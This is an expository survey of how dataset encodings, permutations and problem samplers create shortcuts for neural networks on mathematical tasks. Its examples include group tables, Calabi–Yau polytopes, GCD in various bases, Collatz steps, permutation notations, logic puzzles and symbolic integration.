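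He and Kim padded the table of each of the 602 groups with up to 70 elements with zeros to make it 70 by 70. Only 20 of the groups are simple, so they made the classes more even by generating 400 randomly permuted copies of each simple group's table and 25 of every other table. After training on 5,000 examples, the classifier was right on 98.36% of the rest. Its Matthews correlation, a measure that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.96. He and Kim concluded that it had learned which tables belong to simple groups.

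A rule that uses only the size of the table does equally well. Every group with a prime number of elements is simple, and these make up 19 of the 20 simple groups with up to 70 elements. The other has 60 elements, so the rule "simple if the size is prime" classifies 601 of the 602 groups correctly. In a dataset with He and Kim's numbers of copies, its only errors would be the 400 copies of that group, out of 22,550 tables. Its accuracy would be 98.2% and its Matthews correlation 0.96.

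A classifier could do this without using any facts about prime numbers, by memorizing which 19 sizes go with the answer "simple", since copies of the same groups appear in both the training and the test data. The match in scores does not prove that He and Kim's classifier worked this way, but it means their result is not evidence that the classifier learned anything more. Permuting the tables cannot settle the question, but a test on the 13 groups with 60 elements could, because only one of them is simple and their tables are all the same size.

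He and Kim tested for a related problem in another experiment, in which the classifier had to tell the tables of groups with eight elements from random Latin squares (grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column). There are five such groups, and the classifier did very well when the training data included permuted tables of all five, with a Matthews correlation of 0.91. To check whether it was only recognising familiar permutations, they trained it on some of the groups and tested it on the others. It recognised about 75% of the new groups' tables after training on three groups and 49% after training on two, with large variation between runs. Much of its original success therefore depended on having seen the same groups in training.

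When tables can't be told apart by size, permuting them can make a task impossible for an ordinary network. He and Kim tested whether a classifier could tell if two permuted tables came from the same 12-element group. It was right 49.1% of the time, no better than guessing.

Aslan and colleagues present their experiment as the same problem as He and Kim's, but it was simpler. They divided five groups into two classes, generated 20,000 permuted tables for each class, and trained a network to assign a single table to its class. An MLP scored 50.1%. They describe the tables as 12 by 12 in one place, but the five groups they list all have eight elements, so the tables must have been 8 by 8. There are five groups of each size, and the 12 probably comes from He and Kim's version.

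Without the permutations, this task would only require remembering five tables. Permuting the rows and columns of an 8-by-8 table gives up to 1.6 billion arrangements, and the MLP was given 20,000 examples in total. The test contained no new groups, so the permutations alone account for the failure. Putting each table into a canonical form first made the task easy, which shows that the permuted tables still contained the necessary information. This is the clearest evidence that accuracy can collapse after permutation simply because the learning problem has become harder.

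### Polytopes with 26 vertices

Ewert, Magruder and colleagues (2024), in *Group-invariant machine learning on the Kreuzer-Skarke dataset*, avoid two of the difficulties in interpreting the Calabi–Yau results. They tested models on permuted data without retraining them, and used matrices of the same size.

The Kreuzer–Skarke dataset lists all 473,800,776 reflexive polytopes in four dimensions, which are solids with flat faces. Each gives rise to at least one Calabi–Yau threefold. Ewert and colleagues used the roughly 78,000 polytopes that have exactly 26 vertices. Each polytope is represented by a 4 × 26 matrix whose columns are the coordinates of its vertices. Permuting the columns lists the vertices in a different order, and permuting the rows swaps the coordinate axes. Neither changes the Hodge number h^{1,1}. Because all the matrices are the same size, they need no padding, and the number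 of rows or columns can't help a network predict h^{1,1}.

The target takes 35 values in this set, and always guessing the most common value, 16, is correct 11.28% of the time. Ewert and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the original matrices and tested it on the rest, first in their original order and then with rows and columns permuted.

| Model | Order it ignores by design | Original | Permuted |
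|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | None | 55.02% | 29.70% |
| Convolutional network | None | 56.71% | 30.78% |
| Vision transformer | None | 62.06% | 43.70% |
| PointNet++ | Columns | 95.04% | 86.56% |
| MLP with invariant features | Rows in one part, columns in another | 96.86% | 92.04% |
| Invariant MLP | Rows and columns | 79.30% | 78.45% |

This drop shows that the trained models relied on the order. The same trained models produced the results in both columns, so a harder learning problem cannot explain it. XGBoost and the convolutional network lost almost half of their accuracy when the test matrices were rearranged in a way that doesn't change the answer. They had learned a shortcut, but not only that, since they still did much better than the 11.28% from always answering 16. The vision transformer lost the least of the three. Its input already combined 26 permuted copies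 of each matrix, which may have made it less dependent on any one arrangement.

PointNet++, a network for sets of points in space, ignores the order of the vertices by design, so its 8.5-point drop must come from the order of the four coordinates. Those coordinates can be ordered in only 24 ways, which shows that even a small symmetry can noticeably lower a model's performance if the model is not invariant to it.

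The invariant MLP should give identical answers before and after permutation, so even its small drop of 0.85 points is unexpected. Ewert and colleagues do not explain the drop, which is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Differences of this size elsewhere in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

More surprisingly, the fully invariant model was much less accurate than the two partly invariant ones, even on permuted matrices. Ewert and colleagues suggest that full invariance constrains a network too tightly and creates bottlenecks. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the models also differ in other ways. The invariant MLP predicted h^{1,1} by regression, while the two better models used classification, which Ewert and colleagues observe worked better in general.

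They also compare their results with those of a network from *Machine Learning Kreuzer–Skarke Calabi–Yau Threefolds* (Berglund, Campbell and Jejjala, 2021). It was given only counts, such as the number of vertices of the polytope and its dual (a partner polytope), and the number of points in enlarged copies of both. Permuting the matrix doesn't change these counts. The network scored 46.89%, more than any of the three models without built-in invariance scored on permuted matrices. The comparison is rough, because this score comes from polytopes with any number of vertices and the counts include information about the dual. Still, as with row counting, a few well-chosen numbers gave better results than an ordinary model given the full matrix in an unfamiliar order.

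### Where the field stands

Accuracies on the original order have kept rising. For the 921,497 complete intersection Calabi–Yau fourfolds, the next dimension up, Dao used recurrent networks, which read a matrix as a sequence, and predicted h^{1,1} correctly for 99.9% of test cases. These are in-distribution accuracies, so they do not show how the networks would do if the sequence were in a different order. Counting rows is a less reliable way to predict h^{1,1} here than in the favourable list of threefolds, because only 55% of the fourfold matrices are favourable, according to *Deep learning complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds* (Erbin and Finotello, 2023).

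The most recent overview is Jejjala and Mayorga Peña's *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (2026). Only a few of its roughly 100 pages cover predicting topological properties such as Hodge numbers. Many more cover numerically approximating distances and curvature on these spaces, which physicists need to calculate the properties of particles.

Jejjala and Mayorga Peña cite the study of polytopes with 26 vertices, which reached nearly 97% accuracy, as support for models that respect the symmetries of the data. The scores on permuted matrices support this, since all three models with some built-in invariance stayed above 78% and none of the others reached 44%. But the 97% came from a model that is only partly invariant, tested on matrices in their original order. The same model scored 92% on permuted matrices.

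## How does the notation for numbers and permutations decide what is learned?

You can write a whole number in any base, and each base makes different properties easy to read. In base 10, the last digit of 35 shows that it is divisible by 5, but finding the factor 7 takes a calculation. In base 7, the same number is written 50, so the last digit shows divisibility by 7 but no longer by 5.

### Thirteen divisors out of a hundred

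Charton's base-10 transformer for greatest common divisors, which scored 84.7% with only 13 correct divisors from 1 to 100, follows three rules in nearly all of its answers:

1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor k get the same answer.
2. The answer is correct only if k is a product of prime factors of the base. In base 10 the correct values are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
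3. For any other k, the answer is the largest number on this list that divides k.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 126 is 42, and the rules give 2.

Every number on the list has a divisibility test that uses only trailing digits. The last digit is enough for 2, 5 and 10, and the last two are enough for 4, 20, 25, 50 and 100. Testing for 8 or 40 takes three digits, and testing for 16 or 80 takes four. The network did not learn the remaining products of 2s and 5s up to 100, which are 32 and 64 and would take five and six digits.

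Two random integers have greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²). The values 1, 2, 4 and 5 therefore contribute 60.8, 15.2, 3.8 and 2.4 percentage points to the score, and the other nine values on the list add 2.1. The total is 84.3%, so the partial rule accounts for almost all of the score.

If a network learned every product of the base's prime factors, the same sum would equal 6/π² multiplied by p²/(p² − 1) for each prime factor p. This formula closely matches the accuracy Charton measured in other bases.

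| Base | Prime factors | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy | Correct divisors up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The score drops by 33 percentage points when the base changes from 30 to 31, although the pairs of integers are drawn in the same way. A larger network does not help in base 30, where a network with 300,000 weights scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

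Charton found the gaps with a second test set of about 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100. The base-420 network was right on 96.8% of random pairs but could produce only 38 of the 100 divisors. Reading trailing digits is a shortcut because it does well on random pairs but fails when the divisor has a prime factor that the base lacks.

### The same digits with different training examples

A network can learn more divisors in the same base if the training integers are drawn differently. In the experiments above, 90% of the integers were larger than 100,000, so easy cases such as 6 and 9 almost never appeared. When Charton made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones in the training data, the number of correct divisors rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 44 in base 31. The highest count was 73, in base 2401.

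Charton also made large divisors more common in training, so that a divisor k appeared with frequency proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². With both changes, the network learned to predict 65 divisors correctly in base 10 and up to 91 in several bases above 1,000. Accuracy on random pairs in base 10 fell from 97.6% to 94.3% after the second change, even though the network could now produce 17 more divisors. In base 2, accuracy dropped to 16.5% because the network no longer learned to answer 1, the correct answer for most random pairs.

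Long training sometimes has a similar effect. A base-1000 network learned its 13 divisors, then its training loss stayed flat for 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. The network then learned multiples of 3, which brought its total to 22 correct divisors.

Another variation shows that the networks also used the frequency of the answers. When every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common in training, the accuracy of a base-10 network on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4% over three successive epochs. The network had still learned to sort pairs by the factors of 2 and 5 that they share. But the group sharing neither factor contains pairs with greatest common divisors 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on, and these were now equally common. The network answered 1 for the whole group in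 one epoch, mostly 11 or 19 in the next, and 73 in the one after. In the original experiments, the network used trailing digits to identify the group and gave the group's most common answer, which is also the smallest.

### Squarefree numbers from remainders

A network that reads the digits of n can learn to test whether 4, 9, 25 and other small squares divide it, and this alone would predict whether n is squarefree with about 96.7% accuracy. Lowry-Duda tried to prevent this obvious shortcut by encoding n only as its remainders modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The remainder modulo 2 shows whether n is even, but the only apparent way to tell whether 4 divides n is to reconstruct n from many remainders.

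The networks trained on 1.8 million integers below 10¹³ and reached their best scores within two epochs of 100,000 examples. Much longer training did not improve the scores.

| Target | Most common answer | Odd or even rule | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is n squarefree? | 60.79% | 70.26% | 70.64% |
| Möbius function μ(n) | 39.2% | 50% | 50.98% |

The rule in the third column is to guess "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones, which uses only the remainder modulo 2. It works because the even squarefree numbers are exactly the doubles of the odd squarefree numbers, so up to any large limit there are about half as many even ones as odd ones. For μ, the corresponding rule is to guess 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.

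Lowry-Duda found this explanation by removing inputs. A network that received only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 scored 70.1%. The remainder modulo 3 cannot improve on guessing that odd numbers are squarefree and even numbers are not, because about 61% of odd multiples of 3 are still squarefree, and only about 46% of even numbers not divisible by 3 are. Divisibility by more primes changes the best guess for some numbers, such as odd numbers divisible by 3, 5 and 7, of which only 44% are squarefree. But such numbers are rare, and using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the score only to 70.34%.

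Several other experiments suggest that the networks had not reconstructed n. When given remainders modulo the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1223, the networks predicted squarefreeness no better than chance, although those remainders also determine n. They also did badly at finding the remainder modulo 4 from the original inputs. When Lowry-Duda trained networks only on squarefree numbers, for which μ(n) is either +1 or −1, they again scored about 50%, which is now no better than chance, so all the success on μ had come from recognising numbers with a square factor.

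The new encoding removed one shortcut but exposed another. It also made a correct solution much harder to learn, so the networks ended up further from the intended function than a network that tests small squares in the digits.

### What a theorem about the Möbius function rules out

*On (not) learning the Möbius function* proves that fully connected networks of any depth and width, with normally distributed starting weights, cannot learn μ(n) in any useful way from the remainders or digits of n. The input is either the remainders of n modulo d different primes or d digits of n in a fixed prime base p. Each remainder or digit is represented as a point on a circle; in base 5, for example, the digits 0 to 4 are five equally spaced points.

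Training uses gradient descent with clipped gradients and added random noise. The number of steps, the clipping limit and the precision of the gradients may grow no faster than some fixed power of d. As d increases, the network's chance of having a noticeably lower mean squared error than a function that always returns 0 falls faster than any fixed power of 1/d.

The proof relies on symmetry. With these starting weights, training works the same way in every direction of the input space, so rotating the circles does not change its chance of success. A method that learns μ must therefore be equally able to learn every function obtained from μ by such rotations. Results from number theory show that no single function correlates noticeably with more than a tiny share of these functions, so the gradient is almost the same whichever of them is the target, and the noise hides the small differences.

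Learning μ would require a different encoding, a method that breaks the symmetry, or a type of training that the theorem does not cover. The theorem does not apply to Lowry-Duda's transformers, which learn their representations of tokens. The paper acknowledges that ordinary transformers are not covered, but expects them to fail too. The theorem also applies only when d is large enough and does not specify how large, so it gives no bound for 100 primes.

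The theorem is consistent with 51% accuracy on μ. A network that answers 0 for even numbers and guesses +1 or −1 at random for odd ones is right about half the time, well above the 39.2% from always answering 0. But a wrong sign gives a squared error of 4, so the network's mean squared error is higher than that of always answering 0. Under the theorem, a network could still learn to detect squarefree numbers, but not to predict the sign.

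The choice of base becomes decisive again if we change the function slightly, so that it depends only on whether n has an odd or even number of factors of 2. A network can easily learn something about this function from binary digits, because the number of factors of 2 in n equals the number of zeros at the end of its binary form.

### Collatz steps in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task in which the base affects accuracy even more, though their networks learned much more of the mathematics. In the version of the Collatz sequence they used, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd one by (3n + 1)/2. Their long step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. From 7, the sequence is 11, 17, 26, 13, so the long step applies the odd rule three times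 and halves once, and the answer is 13.

*Transformers know more than they can tell: Learning the Collatz sequence* trained one transformer in each base from 2 to 57 to predict long Collatz steps, on about 300 million examples with numbers up to 10¹². Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

These scores again reflect which numbers each network could handle. The last binary digits of the starting number determine how often each loop runs. Among odd numbers, the first loop runs a times and the second b times in a fraction 1/2^(a+b) of cases. The base-3 network could handle only numbers for which both loops run once, which make up 25% of odd numbers. The base-11 network could also handle numbers for which the first loop runs twice and the second once, which adds 12.5%. In every base, the networks learned these classes of numbers in the same order.

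Most wrong answers came from doing the arithmetic correctly but stopping a loop too early. For example, the long step from 13 goes through 20 and 10 to 5. A network that has learned only one run of the second loop stops at 10, twice the correct answer. In base 27, 71% of the answers were correct, and 93% were either correct or off only by a power of 2.

Even bases have an advantage because the last digit shows whether a number is odd. In an odd base, a number is odd exactly when the sum of its digits is odd, which is the kind of parity problem that Paren used to make features hard to extract. Finding the loop lengths requires more of the number's final binary digits, which are easiest to read in bases divisible by a high power of 2.

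The networks in even bases also learned a cue from the format of the answers, which always end in an odd digit because the result of a long step is always odd. When the base-26 network stopped the second loop too early, the result should have been even, but the network nearly always wrote an odd last digit. In 56% of its errors, the answer differed from a power-of-two multiple of the correct one by a small odd number, often 1, 13 or 169.

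Charton and Narayanan conclude that their networks do not rely on shortcuts, and the learning order the networks share supports this conclusion. The base mostly determined how far each network got through that order, whereas for greatest common divisors it determined which divisors a network learned first. Still, a network that can handle only the simplest quarter of the inputs has learned a small part of the function.

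### A base can be hard without being misleading

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) measures how many training examples a transformer needs in each base to learn a single Collatz step, which maps n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if n is odd. The experiments varied the number of distinct training integers, all up to 200,000, and recorded when the transformer reached 90% accuracy on new ones.

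Carries explain most of the differences. In base 6, the carry out of each position depends only on the digit of n there, not on the incoming carry, so changing one digit of n affects only that digit of 3n + 1 and the next one to the left. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 also depends on the incoming carry, so a change can affect digits further left.

The numbers 173 and 169 differ only in their last digit in both base 6 and base 8. In base 6 they are 445 and 441, and 3n + 1 maps them to 2224 and 2204, which differ in one digit. In base 8 they are 255 and 251, and the results are 1010 and 774, which differ in every position.

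By the same reasoning, bases divisible by 5 should be the easy ones if the rule for odd numbers is 5n + 1. The table gives the number of training integers required, averaged over two runs.

| Base | With 3n + 1 | With 5n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 410 | 9,990 |
| 8 | 6,230 | 10,770 |
| 10 | not tested | 470 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 7,910 |
| 16 | 5,460 | 7,560 |
| 20 | not tested | 1,990 |

Base 6 goes from the easiest base to one of the hardest when the calculation changes, so its advantage comes from the fit between the base and the calculation. Input length does not explain the results, since numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8. Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down the main predictions before training, which makes the carry explanation more convincing. However, that explanation does not account for why base 6 needs fewer examples than base 12, since both have the same simple carries with 3n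 + 1.

Every base reached full accuracy with enough integers. Base 8 therefore makes the rule hard to learn from little data, but it does not introduce a wrong rule that fits the examples.

The experiments also show that an encoding can easily make a network seem to have learned something that is already present in its input. A linear classifier could read the remainder of n modulo 16 perfectly from a trained base-8 network, but also from an untrained network and from the raw digits, because the last two digits in base 8 determine that remainder. For the leading digit of the answer, which depends on many positions, the classifier's accuracy was 61% from the raw digits, 85% from the untrained network and 99.5% from the trained one.

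### Guessing a number from its length

An encoding becomes misleading when it adds a cue that agrees with the target in most examples but not all. Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *xVal* with a language model trained on temperature records. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens. If a number takes four tokens, the input contains four blanks, which reveal the number's length.

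The researchers normalised the temperatures, rounded them to two significant figures and dropped leading zeros. Numbers between 0.1 and 1, such as .23, took two tokens, one for the decimal point and one for the digits. Numbers between 0.01 and 0.1 usually took four; for example, 0.034 became 3.4E-2. A minus sign added one token. The number of blanks therefore revealed both the sign and the approximate size of most numbers.

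The model's predictions were poor overall, but it could tell with very high accuracy whether a number was positive and whether its absolute value was above 0.1 or above 1. The exceptions showed that it was using the number of tokens. For example, 0.030 becomes 3E-2, which takes only two tokens, like .23, and the model predicted values above 0.1 for such numbers. A model that inferred the temperature from the surrounding readings would not be expected to make this error on these numbers in particular.

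An encoding that gives every number the same length removes the cue but can introduce others. With three encodings that split each number into several tokens in a fixed format, models often predicted 0.1 when the true value was close to 1. The most common digits in the data were 100 and the most common exponent was E-3, which together make 0.1. But 100E-2, which is 1, was much more common than 100E-3, so the models had learned how common each part was but not which parts go together. An encoding with a single token for the whole number avoided this error.

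Irregular splitting can also make numbers hard to read without suggesting a wrong answer. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small network could pick the largest of five numbers from language models' representations of them. Using representations from BERT, which splits text into pieces of varying length, the network was right 52% of the time for numbers up to 9,999, compared with 20% for guessing. It did better with representations built from single characters. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT's splitting is the cause, because numbers close in value can break into very different pieces.

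### Six ways to write a permutation

Permutations allow a cleaner comparison because they have several standard notations, each of which specifies the permutation completely. *PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026) uses six. The table shows the permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4.

| Notation | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| One-line | 3 1 2 5 4 | The image of each number in turn |
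| Cycle | (1 3 2)(4 5) | Where repeated application leads |
| Inversion vector | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | For each value, how many larger values come before it |
| Lehmer code | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) | For each position, how many smaller values come after it |
| Reduced word | s₂ s₁ s₄ | A shortest series of swaps of neighbours |
| RSK | 1 2 4 / 3 5 and 1 3 4 / 2 5 | Two tables produced by a sorting procedure |

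An inversion is a pair of values in the wrong order. The number of inversions always equals the number of swaps in a reduced word, which is three in the example. A network can therefore count inversions by measuring the length of a reduced word. The same method failed on the temperatures, but here a theorem guarantees the answer. Similarly, the length of the top row in the RSK tables equals the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is 1, 2, 4 in the example.

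Kvinge trained a transformer with 75 million weights on 39.8 million examples of 306 tasks, including translation between the notations. The network had difficulty counting inversions unless the permutation was written as a reduced word, and finding longest subsequences unless it was written as RSK tables. RSK was the hardest notation overall. For some difficult tasks, Kvinge trained the network to write an intermediate result first. To count inversions, for instance, it first wrote the permutation as a reduced word, the notation that made counting easy.

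The effect of notation is largest when a network has few examples. One test used mHeight, a quantity that depends on sets of four values in a particular relative order. One-line notation lists the values in order of position, so these patterns are visible, whereas cycle notation scatters them. Kvinge trained networks on about 12,000 examples balanced between three answers.

| Notation | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the 306 tasks |
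|---|---|---|
| One-line | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Lehmer code | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Inversion vector | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Reduced word | 73.3% | 92.7% |
| RSK | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Cycle | 55.2% | 85.2% |

Pretraining reduced the gap between the best and worst notations from 44 percentage points to 11. This may be because it included practice translating between notations, though it also included many related tasks. The best notation depends on the task. On a research-level problem about products of Schubert polynomials, which are polynomials indexed by permutations, networks trained from scratch did best with reduced words, reaching 83%, compared with 65% for one-line notation.

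A 2025 workshop paper, *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations*, found that performance with a given notation can change considerably with the number of examples and the type of network. With enough examples, networks learned most tasks in any notation. Most differences between the notations therefore resemble the difference between base 6 and base 8, where the harder notation requires more data. If a notation had instead led networks to learn a rule that was usually right, such as one based on the number of blanks for a temperature, more examples from the same source might not have corrected the errors.

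Networks can reach equal accuracy by different methods. In *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026) trained small transformers on several notations for the same permutations and compared their internal computations. For the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the networks learned similar computations whichever notation they were trained on. For other quantities the results varied more, and some networks used algorithms specific to their notation.

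## Can a network read traces of the program that generated the problems?

Programs generate most mathematical training sets, because a network may need millions of examples. A program can draw a problem at random and then solve it, or choose the answer first and build a problem around it. Starting from the answer often takes much less computation, but it produces a different mix of problems.

A program that generates factoring exercises can draw a number from 4 to 81 and factor it, or draw two numbers from 2 to 9 and multiply them. Half of the numbers drawn directly are odd, but only a quarter of the products are, because a product is odd only if both factors are. Among the products, 12 turns up four times as often as 49, and 67 never appears. Both methods produce correct exercises, but if a dataset took half of its numbers from each and the task was to identify which method produced each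 number, a network could be right 62.5% of the time just by checking whether the last digit is odd.

### Logic puzzles from two samplers

Zhang and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of this problem, using a class of logic puzzles they call SimpleLogic. Each puzzle gives some facts ("Alice is tender"), some rules ("If tender, then homely" and "If homely, then proud") and a query (is Alice proud?). The label is "true" if the query can be proved and "false" otherwise. Proving that Alice is proud takes two steps, so this puzzle has a reasoning depth of 2. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the label. A puzzle has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, one to three conditions per rule, and a depth of at most 6.

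A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions are all met, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until no new facts appear.

Zhang and colleagues chose BERT's weights by hand to prove that it can represent this procedure. The first layer parses the text, each middle layer applies all the rules once, and the last layer applies them once more and outputs the answer. A network with n layers can therefore solve any puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The 12-layer version they built solved every puzzle up to depth 10. This means BERT is large enough for the task, but the proof does not show that training can find these weights.

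Drawing puzzles uniformly from the whole space would be useless for training, since more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two other samplers:

- The rules-first sampler draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and computes its label by forward chaining.
- The labels-first sampler arranges the adjectives in layers and marks each one true or false at random. It then writes rules that agree with the marks. An adjective marked true gets a rule whose conditions are true adjectives from the layer before, and one marked false gets a rule whose conditions are false. Finally, it adds random rules, leaving out any that would prove a false adjective.

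Both samplers can produce any puzzle in the space, but with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 puzzles with each sampler, 80,000 per depth, and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table gives percentage accuracy by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
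| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well on puzzles from either sampler, so neither network had fully learned it. But they failed differently. The network trained on rules-first puzzles still scored 99.3% on labels-first puzzles of depth 2, and its accuracy fell steadily with depth. It may have learned to follow a proof for a few steps and relied on cues for longer proofs.

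The network trained on labels-first puzzles scored 53.0% on rules-first puzzles of depth 2, but its accuracy rose to 69.2% at depth 6. If it had followed the first steps correctly and made mistakes in later ones, it would have done worse on deeper puzzles, so it was probably classifying many of them by something other than a proof.

Training on both kinds of puzzle did not solve the problem. The resulting network scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new puzzles from the same mixture, but Zhang and colleagues then changed the labels-first sampler slightly, so that true adjectives tended to have more alternative proofs. On these puzzles, it scored 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6.

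### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Adding a rule can make more queries provable but never fewer, so when a sampler picks rules at random, puzzles with more rules are more often labeled true. In the rules-first data, 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules are labeled true, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

The number of facts has the same effect, while the average number of conditions per rule has the opposite effect, because more conditions make a rule harder to trigger. Zhang and colleagues found all three correlations with both samplers and with uniform sampling. The strength of the correlations varied between samplers, so a shortcut based on them does not transfer.

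Logic guarantees only how adding a rule can affect the label of a given puzzle. The correlation between the number of rules and the label across a dataset also depends on how the puzzles are sampled. A sampler that gave more rules to puzzles with false labels could cancel or reverse the correlation. Zhang and colleagues removed it for puzzles with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the rules-first data. They discarded puzzles until half of those at each rule count were true, while keeping each rule count's share of the puzzles the same. The table shows the effect at depth 6.

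| Trained on | Tested on rules-first | Tested on balanced | Tested on labels-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The original network lost 7 points on balanced puzzles, so it had used the number of rules or something closely related to it. Discarding puzzles by label and rule count also changes how other features correlate with the label. The network trained on balanced puzzles did better than the original network on all three tests, including the original one. On labels-first puzzles it scored almost 11 points higher than the original network, but still 26 points lower than on balanced puzzles, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

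### Can a sampler remove every such cue?

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing all these features together is infeasible, because there are countless features and the computation needed to remove them grows quickly. If a share p of the puzzles with a given feature are true, and p is more than half, balancing keeps all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. The sampler must generate 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles to end up with the same number.

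Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so building a set with equal numbers of true and false puzzles requires generating about 5.5 times as many puzzles as the set will contain. If the average rule length is also held in a narrow range, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, 99.1% are true and the factor is 55.6. Balancing the number of rules alone took ten times the usual sampling, or 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Extending the balancing from 80 rules to 110 would have taken more than 100 times the usual sampling.

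These drawbacks come from generating one random query per puzzle and discarding the surplus. All three features depend only on the facts and rules, so a sampler could instead generate two queries for each set of facts and rules, one provable and one not. This would balance all three features, along with every other feature of the facts and rules, including those that nobody has thought of. The second query takes almost no extra computation, because forward chaining finds all the provable adjectives in a single run.

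The sampler would still have to discard any set of rules that proves every adjective. In the hardest case above, where 0.9% of random queries are false, at least 0.9% of the sets contain an unprovable adjective, and each of these yields two puzzles. Ignoring the requirement for equal numbers at each depth, the amount of sampling therefore increases by at most the same factor of 55.6. The increase is smaller if the unprovable adjectives are spread over many sets.

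Paired queries would not remove cues that involve the query itself. For example, an adjective that is the conclusion of five rules is more likely to be provable than one with a single rule. A sampler could balance this number too, and then the number of those rules whose conditions are all facts. But checking whether a rule's conditions are facts is already the first step of a proof. If we keep adding features to balance, they eventually include the proof itself, which always predicts the label.

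Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that no dataset can be free of predictive features, but the computation needed for sampling is not the main reason. Their estimates of that computation also do not show that removing simple counts of facts and rules is infeasible. The number of rules is the only feature whose effect they measured by removing it.

### Integrals built forwards and backwards

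Symbolic integration is well suited to building problems from their answers, because differentiating a formula is routine but integrating one can be very hard. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained transformers to read a function and write its integral. They generated examples in three ways.

Forward generation draws a random function and passes it to a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas. If the system finds an integral, the function and its integral go into the dataset. The network therefore never trains on functions that the system cannot integrate.

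Backward generation draws a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. This always works, but it rarely produces some simple problems. One of Lample and Charton's examples is x³ sin(x), whose integral is

−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x).

The program would have to draw all four terms with exactly these coefficients for the derivative to simplify to x³ sin(x) and produce this problem.

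The third method uses integration by parts, the identity ∫f·g′ = f·g − ∫f′·g. If the dataset already contains the integral of f′·g, the program can work out the integral of f·g′ without an algebra system. For example, if f = x and g = sin(x), the known integral of sin(x) gives x sin(x) + cos(x) as the integral of x cos(x).

The direction of generation affects the lengths of the formulas. Forward generation tends to pair short problems with long answers, as with x³ sin(x), and backward generation tends to pair long problems with short answers. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) reports that a network trained only on forward examples scored 17.2% on backward ones, with similar results in the other direction.

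This low score is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the results on logic puzzles. In a true-or-false puzzle, a cue can reveal the whole answer, but here the network must write out a complete formula, which Lample and Charton could check by differentiating. No simple feature such as length is enough to produce a correct integral. The network may have learned methods that suit only one kind of formula, or it may have failed because it had rarely seen such long problems. Comparing forward and backward problems of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

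Lample and Charton also trained on all three kinds of data together. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* questions whether this solves the problem or just teaches the network several sets of patterns. The experiment with mixed logic puzzles supports this doubt, since that network did well on both samplers but failed on a small variation of one. The paper also criticises the generators for producing training and test expressions that are far too similar. If two problems differ only in their coefficients, a network can solve one by adapting a memorised answer to the other.

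### A program that recovered the sampling rule

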